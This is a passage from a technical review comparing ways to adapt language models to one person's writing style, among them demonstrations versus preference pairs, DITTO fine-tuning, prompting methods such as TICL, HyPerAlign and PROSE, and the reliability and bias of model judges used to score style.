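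This suggests that a company buying 10,000 labels doesn't need to choose the split precisely, although a 10% tolerance is generous when training improves the score only slightly. On the helpfulness task, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 2.0 before training and about 2.3 afterwards. Ten percent of 2.3 is 0.23, so a split could lose about three-quarters of the improvement and still count as near-optimal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the wide range of near-optimal splits for this model may partly reflect how little training improved it.

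The range also tended to widen as models grew, partly because the tolerance was a percentage of the best accuracy. A tolerance of 10% allows a loss of 4 points when the best accuracy is 40%, but 8 points when it is 80%. When Wang and colleagues fixed the permitted loss in points instead, the widening largely remained for the Qwen models but weakened for the Llama models, and in maths it reversed.

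An even split can miss the near-optimal range even when that range is wide, because the range may lie mostly to one side. With a stricter tolerance of 5%, spending half the budget on demonstrations missed the range in 80% of cases for Llama models on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues recommend trying five splits on the smallest model in a family and using the middle of the range that works. In their tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, this gave a near-optimal split for the larger model in 94.3% of cases at the same tolerance. Most of these results come from single training runs, although three repeated runs on two tasks gave similar patterns.

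They also looked at prices where a demonstration cost up to ten times as much as a pair. The range of near-optimal budget splits generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive. To see a possible reason, suppose the budget is $10, a demonstration costs $0.01 and a pair costs $0.001. Spending a quarter of the money on demonstrations buys 250 of them and 7,500 pairs, while spending three-quarters buys 750 and 2,500. Both splits include hundreds of demonstrations to get past the cold start and thousands of pairs to learn from afterwards.

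### Ten labels from one person

Wang and colleagues left budgets below 5,000 out of their scaling analysis because the results were noisy and the best split kept changing. When they included budgets down to 1,000, the trends were still visible but weaker. They advise anyone with about 1,000 labels to try all the splits directly. Someone with ten labels can't do this, since they would need more labels to find out which split worked.

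The smallest budget that Raghavendra and colleagues tried was 100, while the direct test used only four emails. Their results favour demonstrations at small budgets, as the DITTO result does, but there are three reasons to be careful about extrapolating them to a budget of ten.

First, the sweep started from pretrained-only models, while the model in the email experiment could already write emails.

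Second, the tasks had a shared standard, such as a correct answer or a summary that most people would find useful, and none required a model to match one person. Ten labels from one person might be worth more than ten from a crowd because they are more consistent, or less because the target is more unusual.

The third reason is the training schedule. Raghavendra and colleagues went through each dataset twice in batches of 16, so 100 labels gave about 13 updates. Their learning rate for DPO was a tenth of the one for SFT. With so few small steps, DPO may hardly have changed the model, and this, rather than the kind of label, could explain some of SFT's lead at the smallest budgets. On the same schedule, ten labels would give two updates. DITTO made 40 updates from its few demonstrations, so the sweep is weak evidence of how DITTO would compare with preference training at this size.

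A direct test with ten labels would be easy to run. One group could write ten emails each. Another could write five, train a model with DITTO, and make five judgements on its output. Five judgements are probably too few to train on, but they are enough to pick the best of six versions of the model by knockout, such as versions saved after different numbers of training rounds. Since DITTO gets worse after about six rounds, choosing when to stop might improve the model more than a tenth email would.

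### Judging what one cannot write

The break-even formula applies only if the person can write a good demonstration of what they want, and often they can't. A manager may recognise a clear legal summary without being able to draft one, however much time they spend.

A simple model shows roughly where the advantage shifts between demonstrations and comparisons. Suppose response quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the person always identifies the better of two responses. The better of two model outputs averages 0.56 above the model's mean. Suppose also that the person's own writing has an average quality of 5.

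| Model's average quality | Average quality of the chosen output | Person's own writing |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.56 | 5 |
| 4.4 | 4.96 | 5 |
| 4.8 | 5.36 | 5 |

When the model is far below the person's level, even the better of its two outputs is poor, and a demonstration is a much better example to learn from. Once the model comes within 0.56 of the person, the outputs they choose are better than what they would have written. Imitating more demonstrations would keep the model near 5, while further rounds of choosing could raise it above that. Real judges make mistakes, so the model has to get closer to the person's level before their choices are better than their demonstrations.

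In GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of professional work, experts rated 47.6% of the outputs from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than a human professional's. A method like DITTO, which always labels the human version as the winner, would therefore have been wrong or arbitrary on nearly half of those tasks. Current models are considerably stronger. This problem doesn't arise when the aim is to sound like a particular author rather than to write better than they do.

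Experiments with human labels have found this reversal. In the study of book summaries mentioned earlier, reinforcement learning from comparisons did better than copying demonstrations. Judging a summary is easier than writing one, since a reader can notice that a key event is missing without knowing how to fit the whole plot into a paragraph.

Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. Computer scientists call this a *generation-verification gap*. Swamy and colleagues argue that the gap also affects what a model can learn from preferences. In their maze example, a learner can recognise a good route once it knows that good routes reach the exit without crossing walls, but to produce one it needs to know which way to turn in every cell. A reward model has to recognise good outputs and a policy has to produce them, so the reward model may need fewer labels.

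Swamy and colleagues tested this by training models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one model directly on human preference pairs with DPO. For the other, they first used the same pairs to train a reward model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and they trained the policy with DPO on the best and worst. Both versions started from the same SFT model and used the same training settings. The version with a reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same as they reduced the number of human labels.

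Both versions used the same human labels, so the extra performance came from using them better. More training text doesn't seem to explain it, because nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped. Swamy and colleagues say coverage doesn't explain all of it either, because both versions were regularised in the same way. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as a full-sized one, which fits the idea that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

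The hypothesis also predicts when the gain should disappear, and Swamy and colleagues tested two cases. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, so writing one was hardly more complicated than judging one, and the reward model added about 1 point at most. In the second, they replaced the usual standard of quality with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary follows the wording of a particular human-written one. A learner has to know the human summary to judge by that standard, and if it knows the summary, it can write it out. The reward model gave no improvement in this case.

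These experiments compare two ways of using preferences, so they don't give a value of $k$. But they suggest that the email experiment's figure is too high as a general estimate, because its DPO models were trained without a separate reward model and may not have used all the information in the 500 judgements.

How much of the labelling effort was wasted depends on what kind of task imitating one person is. Judging whether an email is clear and polite is like judging an ordinary summary, and a reward model could probably learn to do it from fewer labels than a policy would need. Judging whether an email sounds like a particular author is closer to the ROUGE-L case, because a learner that could reliably recognise the author's habits would already know most of what it needs to write the email. Four examples of those habits teach them more directly than several hundred comparisons of emails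 that lack them.

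## The same demonstrations in a prompt, and how style is judged

Pasting demonstrations into the prompt can also teach a model, without any training. This did worse than DITTO in Shaikh and colleagues' benchmarks, but later work with larger models found the reverse. If a prompt is enough, the advantage of four emails over 500 judgements comes mostly from the emails, not from fine-tuning on them.

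### A prompt built from mistakes

Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning, or TICL, is Cho and colleagues' counterpart to DITTO for models that nobody trains further. It starts with seven texts by one author and builds a long prompt from them:

1. Set one text aside and put others in the prompt, each with the task it answers.
2. Have the model attempt the task whose answer is missing.
3. Show the model its attempt next to the author's real text. Ask it to explain how the styles differ and whether the attempt is consistent with the author's style.
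4. If the attempt is not consistent, store it under that task as a bad example, together with the explanation.
5. Repeat this for each text, going through the set four times, and keep the version of the prompt that does best on validation tasks according to a model judge.

The prompt can collect up to 28 failed attempts, while DITTO draws 280 samples. Each attempt comes from a prompt that already contains earlier corrections. When Cho and colleagues generated attempts for all the texts at once, the attempts tended to repeat the same faults.

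As with DITTO, a model gains most from corrections of its own mistakes. GPT-4o's outputs won 31.0% of comparisons with the student authors' real texts when it used a TICL prompt it had built itself, 21.0% when it used plain examples, and 18.3% when it used the TICL prompt Claude 3 Sonnet had built.

Most of the gain came from the explanations. Adding failed attempts without explanations raised GPT-4o's score from 21.0% to 23.5%, and adding the explanations raised it to 31.0%. Claude's results were similar. This suggests that pasting judged preference pairs into a prompt would achieve little unless the person also explained their choices.

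### Large prompted models against a small trained one

Cho and colleagues tested TICL on authors from the same two collections, the students' emails and essays in CMCC and the news articles in CCAT. The table gives each method's win rate against DITTO, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Method | Model | CMCC | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | GPT-4o | 9.0% | 21.0% |
| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4o | 42.5% | 76.5% |
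| TICL | GPT-4o | 53.0% | 82.5% |
| No examples | Claude 3 Sonnet | 12.0% | 54.0% |
| Examples in the prompt | Claude 3 Sonnet | 74.0% | 86.5% |
| TICL | Claude 3 Sonnet | 79.5% | 91.5% |

TICL's scores for individual CMCC authors average higher than these figures, at 59.5% with GPT-4o and 84.5% with Claude. The two sets of figures are inconsistent, but the methods rank in the same order in both.

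DITTO ran on Mistral 7B, while the prompts went to models that are almost certainly much larger. The results therefore show only that a strong model with a prompt can beat a weak model with training, not whether prompting is better than training. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out the same problem in earlier studies, some of which fine-tuned smaller models and prompted larger ones.

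TICL could not simply replace DITTO on the smaller model. In preliminary tests, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini kept writing in the style of the examples marked as bad. Cho and colleagues conclude that TICL needs a model that understands long prompts well.

On the news articles, Claude with no examples beat a model trained on the author's own articles 54% of the time. Cho and colleagues suspect that Claude had seen some of these articles in training, so the student texts are a better guide. On the student texts, GPT-4o with plain examples lost to DITTO, and GPT-4o with TICL was only slightly ahead of DITTO.

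For someone who just wants good emails, the difference in model size hardly matters. The strongest models are often available only through an online service, where DITTO may not be an option. With a prompt, the user can switch to a better model as soon as one appears, though the prompt should then be rebuilt for the new model. A TICL prompt is long, which adds to the cost of every email, although providers can reduce this cost by storing repeated prompts.

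### Describing the writer in words

A prompt can contain a description of the author's style instead of the texts. Gârbacea and Tan (2025), in *HyPerAlign*, had a language model read an author's texts and propose up to ten hypotheses about the author, such as a habit of using slang or a preference for statistics over opinions. A second model then wrote new text from those hypotheses.

One of their tests used lightly edited versions of the four emails about the ice cream social and the cancelled seminar. The new task was to invite friends to Thanksgiving dinner. Mistral 7B, using the hypotheses, beat DITTO on the same model in every comparison. But the judge also used the hypotheses and was not given the emails. Gârbacea and Tan acknowledge that this rewards outputs for following the description they came from, and they repeated the evaluation with a judge that was given the author's texts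 instead.

| Model using the hypotheses | Judge saw | Four emails | CMCC | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Hypotheses | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | Author's texts | 47.5% | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | Hypotheses | 100% | 97% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | Author's texts | 37.5% | 53% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B | Hypotheses | 70% | 74% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B | Author's texts | 100% | 79% | 61% |

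These are win rates against DITTO. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the judge throughout, but GPT-4 went from a perfect score on the emails to a loss when the judge was given different material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar pattern on seven benchmarks, where the material given to the judge mattered more than which of three judges was used.

The 47.5% for Mistral on the four emails is the most direct evidence about fine-tuning, since both methods used the same small model and the same demonstrations. It suggests that they did about equally well, but it comes from 19 wins in 40 comparisons, all on one prompt. The comparison also isn't quite equal, because a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the hypotheses.

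The winning invitation from Mistral also shows a weakness of the method. It ended by repeating a line from the ice cream email, "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone!", which makes no sense for a Thanksgiving dinner. The hypotheses included that line as an example of the author's humour. DITTO's invitation copied no jokes but was much blander.

On the news articles, DITTO beat a style description in most cases when the judge saw real texts. Much of a news reporter's style may lie in structural details that are hard to capture in a short list. Cho and colleagues got very different results on CCAT when they gave GPT-4o the articles themselves, but they also used different authors and a different judge.

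Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, compared descriptions of a user's preferences with examples of the user's writing on the same models. Their method, PROSE, writes a draft from the current description, compares it with the user's text and revises the description, up to five times. It then splits the description into separate preferences and drops any that the user's other texts don't support.

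The PROSE evaluation used simulated users, each played by GPT-4o with a fixed list of preferences. The method updated its description after each of five demonstrations. The scoring scale runs from −2, for text that clearly contradicts the preferences, to +2, for text that clearly shows them. The table gives averages over four models.

| Information in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.00 |
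| Description by an earlier method, CIPHER | 0.14 |
| Description by PROSE | 1.07 |
| The user's texts | 1.37 |
| The user's texts and PROSE's description | 1.49 |
| The user's true preferences | 1.83 |

The user's own texts worked better than a description of them, except with GPT-4o, where PROSE's descriptions were slightly ahead (1.35 versus 1.32). The texts were better for teaching overall form, such as writing like a tweet, while descriptions were better for tone. Descriptions used about a tenth as many prompt tokens.

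This test probably overstates how well descriptions work. Someone had already written down each simulated user's style as a short list, so a perfect description existed. Real people may have no such list, which would fit the weak results of the participants' own prompts in the email study.

### Training and prompting on the same model

Shaikh and colleagues provide the only large comparison of DITTO with pasted examples on the same model, Mistral 7B. DITTO did far better in both collections. Together with TICL's failure on that model, this suggests that small models need training to make good use of a few demonstrations. None of these studies trained a large model with DITTO, so it is unknown how much training would add to GPT-4o or Claude.

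*InterviewSim* (2026) compared prompting with another kind of fine-tuning, using interviews to make Qwen3-8B answer questions as 100 different people would. For each person, the researchers either trained a separate adapter on about 1,375 answers or put 100 answers in the prompt. Training gave a closer match to the person's style than prompting did (77.8% similarity against 74.8%), but more answers contradicted what the person had said (16.6% against 13.8%). Training seems to be slightly better for teaching how someone talks and worse for teaching what they know, though it had far more answers to learn from.

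*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning on three sizes of Gemma model. Fine-tuning often beat prompting with as few as 10 to 100 examples. The paper also tested models fine-tuned on prompts that already contained examples. This combination usually did at least as well as the better of the two methods, but with very few examples it was only about as good as prompting alone. The tasks had reference answers and the training was ordinary fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to DITTO. It is still a reason to try a DITTO model with the emails kept in its prompt.

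Additional examples are probably more useful for training than for prompting. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried up to 20 excerpts per author in a prompt and got the best results with five. Shaikh and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations in GPT-4's prompt, and its win rate against DITTO stayed well below 50%. By contrast, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on authors' books, using an average of 583 times as many tokens as its prompts contained. Even a comparison on one model can therefore be unequal if one method receives much more of the author's writing.

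### How well judges recognise an author

Most of these results depend on a language model's judgement of style. To check such a judge, researchers give it samples by one author and ask which of two new texts that author wrote. In the CMCC tests below, both new texts answered the same prompt, so the judge could not identify the author by topic.

| Judge | Samples shown | Correct author chosen |
|---|---|---|
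| GPT-4 (Shaikh and colleagues) | 1 | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o, explaining its answer first | 1 | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o, explaining its answer first | 5 | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, explaining its answer first | 5 | 68.2% |
| Human annotators | 5 | 85.4% |

Showing GPT-4o more samples helped much more than asking it for an explanation. The human annotators worked on 100 items, so their apparent four-point disadvantage could easily be chance. Asking GPT-4o to rate each text from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between two lowered its accuracy to 55.0%, mainly because it gave both texts the same score.

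Random mistakes by a judge make two methods look more alike. They shrink a win rate's distance from 50% by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, just as random labelling errors weaken preference pairs. A method that is really closer to the author 80% of the time would get a win rate of 69% from a judge with 82% accuracy, and 78% from one with 97% accuracy. These mistakes don't change the point where two methods are equal, but they make it harder to find. If GPT-4 judged the direct test and was as accurate as in the table, its 20 comparisons held about as much information as 8 error-free ones. Telling two imitations apart is probably harder than telling two people apart, so the equivalent number may be lower than 8.

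Cho and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the ten authors in each collection whom GPT-4o recognised best. Its accuracy on these authors rose to 96.6% on CMCC and 96.8% on CCAT, compared with 80.5% for all 40 CCAT authors when the wrong text was on a similar topic. The two higher figures are somewhat inflated because the same tests were used to choose the authors. With only 50 comparisons per author, some of the ten were probably chosen by luck.

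GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across the CCAT authors, and the selection probably also favours those with consistent, distinctive styles, because they are likely to be easier to recognise. The results may therefore not hold for someone whose emails vary a lot or sound like everyone else's. The selection may also give TICL with GPT-4o an advantage over DITTO, because a style that a model can recognise from five samples may be easier for it to copy from a prompt.

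### Bias toward some kinds of text

Systematic bias is more serious than random error because it can change which method wins. Language models tend to favour their own outputs. Shaikh and colleagues used an older version of GPT-4 as the judge because the Turbo versions were more biased in this way. In a check, their judge chose an author's real text over GPT-4's attempt without examples 98.8% of the time. That rules out a very strong bias, but a weaker one could still matter when two outputs are close.

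*Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) shows how much two judges can differ on the same texts. A Gemini model and an OpenAI model each chose between a real text and a model's version for 249 items. For one of the models tested, both judges picked the real text on 141 items, but only the Gemini judge picked it on another 85. With a single judge, the result would have depended heavily on which one the researchers used.

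In Cho and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o judged its own outputs, but Claude's outputs did better, so self-preference does not explain the main result. The judge's instructions may still have helped TICL, because they list the same eight features of style as TICL's prompt, including length, format and punctuation. The judge also helped choose each author's final TICL prompt. Without that step, GPT-4o's win rate against the authors fell from 31.0% to 22.5%, although Claude's barely changed.

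The instructions also penalise odd text such as "random signatures". DITTO's sample essay for one student ended with "Sincely, ID# 20123452", where the real author had signed off as number 20. To make the comparison fairer, Cho and colleagues discarded DITTO outputs that were repetitive or contained stray formatting, then sampled again. This focuses the comparison more on style but hides how often the small model failed.

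### Competing with the authors' own texts

Cho and colleagues also compared each method's outputs with what the authors had actually written for the same tasks, because one method can beat another without matching the author.

| Method | Model | CMCC | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Mistral 7B | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4o | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| TICL | GPT-4o | 31.0% | 28.0% |
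| Examples in the prompt | Claude 3 Sonnet | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| TICL | Claude 3 Sonnet | 54.5% | 57.0% |

DITTO falls well short of its demonstrators here. Its 77.1% average in Shaikh and colleagues' benchmarks doesn't show this gap, because those benchmarks compared it only with other models. The direct test has the same limitation: even if DPO had matched DITTO after 500 pairs, both might still have been far from the author's style.

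Cho and colleagues treat a win rate of at least 50% as a sign that the judge cannot distinguish the outputs from the author's texts. Claude with TICL met that standard in both collections. But a judge that guessed at random would also give every method 50%, so showing that a method matches an author requires a better judge than showing that it beats another method. A judge that accurately tells two people apart may still fail to tell a person from a good imitation.

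A score above 50% is stranger, since an imitation shouldn't seem more like the author's writing than the author's own text does. This may happen because the judge compared both texts with samples from the author's training data, which the model had also used. A person writing something new may drift from their earlier habits, while a model can stick to them closely or even repeat phrases. Shaikh and colleagues' benchmark avoided this problem by showing the judge a text that the models had not seen.

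### What a style score leaves out

Cho and colleagues told their judge to ignore content, which makes sense for measuring style but means that a version could win with its facts wrong. In one news task, an article about oil and the economy of Chad, the real article put the country's external debt at $817 million in 1996, while DITTO's version gave $355 million. GPT-4o with plain examples and GPT-4o with TICL each quoted a finance minister, but the names differed.

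Simple automatic measures don't make style easy to judge. In tests of their benchmark, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well a model had captured a user's preferences and the number of edits separating its text from the user's (a correlation of −0.11). Scores from a model judge that checked each preference separately had a correlation of 0.73 with how well the preferences were captured. The researchers also used a model to score how well the preferences were captured, so some of that agreement could come from tendencies the two judges share.

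### What the writers themselves chose

People shown an email written in their name know what they would have written, and they care about more than style. Cho and colleagues avoided human evaluation partly because untrained readers are unreliable at identifying authors. That is a good reason not to ask strangers, but it doesn't apply to people judging imitations of their own writing.

The 16 people in Shaikh and colleagues' email study judged imitations of their own writing, and they put DITTO's win rate about 17 points ahead of that of GPT-4 with demonstrations. On the student texts, the GPT-4 judge put the same two methods only about 8 points apart. The gaps are not directly comparable, because win rates depend on which other methods are included, but a smaller gap is what one would expect if the GPT-4 judge favoured text by GPT-4.

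In that study, people judged imitations of their own style and preferred those from a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DITTO to those from GPT-4, a larger and much stronger model that had the same demonstrations in its prompt. This is better evidence for training than any of the model judges' scores, although that version of GPT-4 is now far behind the best models and its prompt was simpler than TICL's.

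No comparable evidence exists for the newer prompting methods. In a study by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 16 people preferred the outputs of PROSE combined with examples to those of examples alone 69.4% of the time, but the styles belonged to simulated users. Cho and colleagues, and Gârbacea and Tan, used model judges in their comparisons with DITTO. A small study could provide the missing evidence by giving each participant's four emails to one large model, once through a prompt and once through DITTO, and asking the participant which new email they would rather send.
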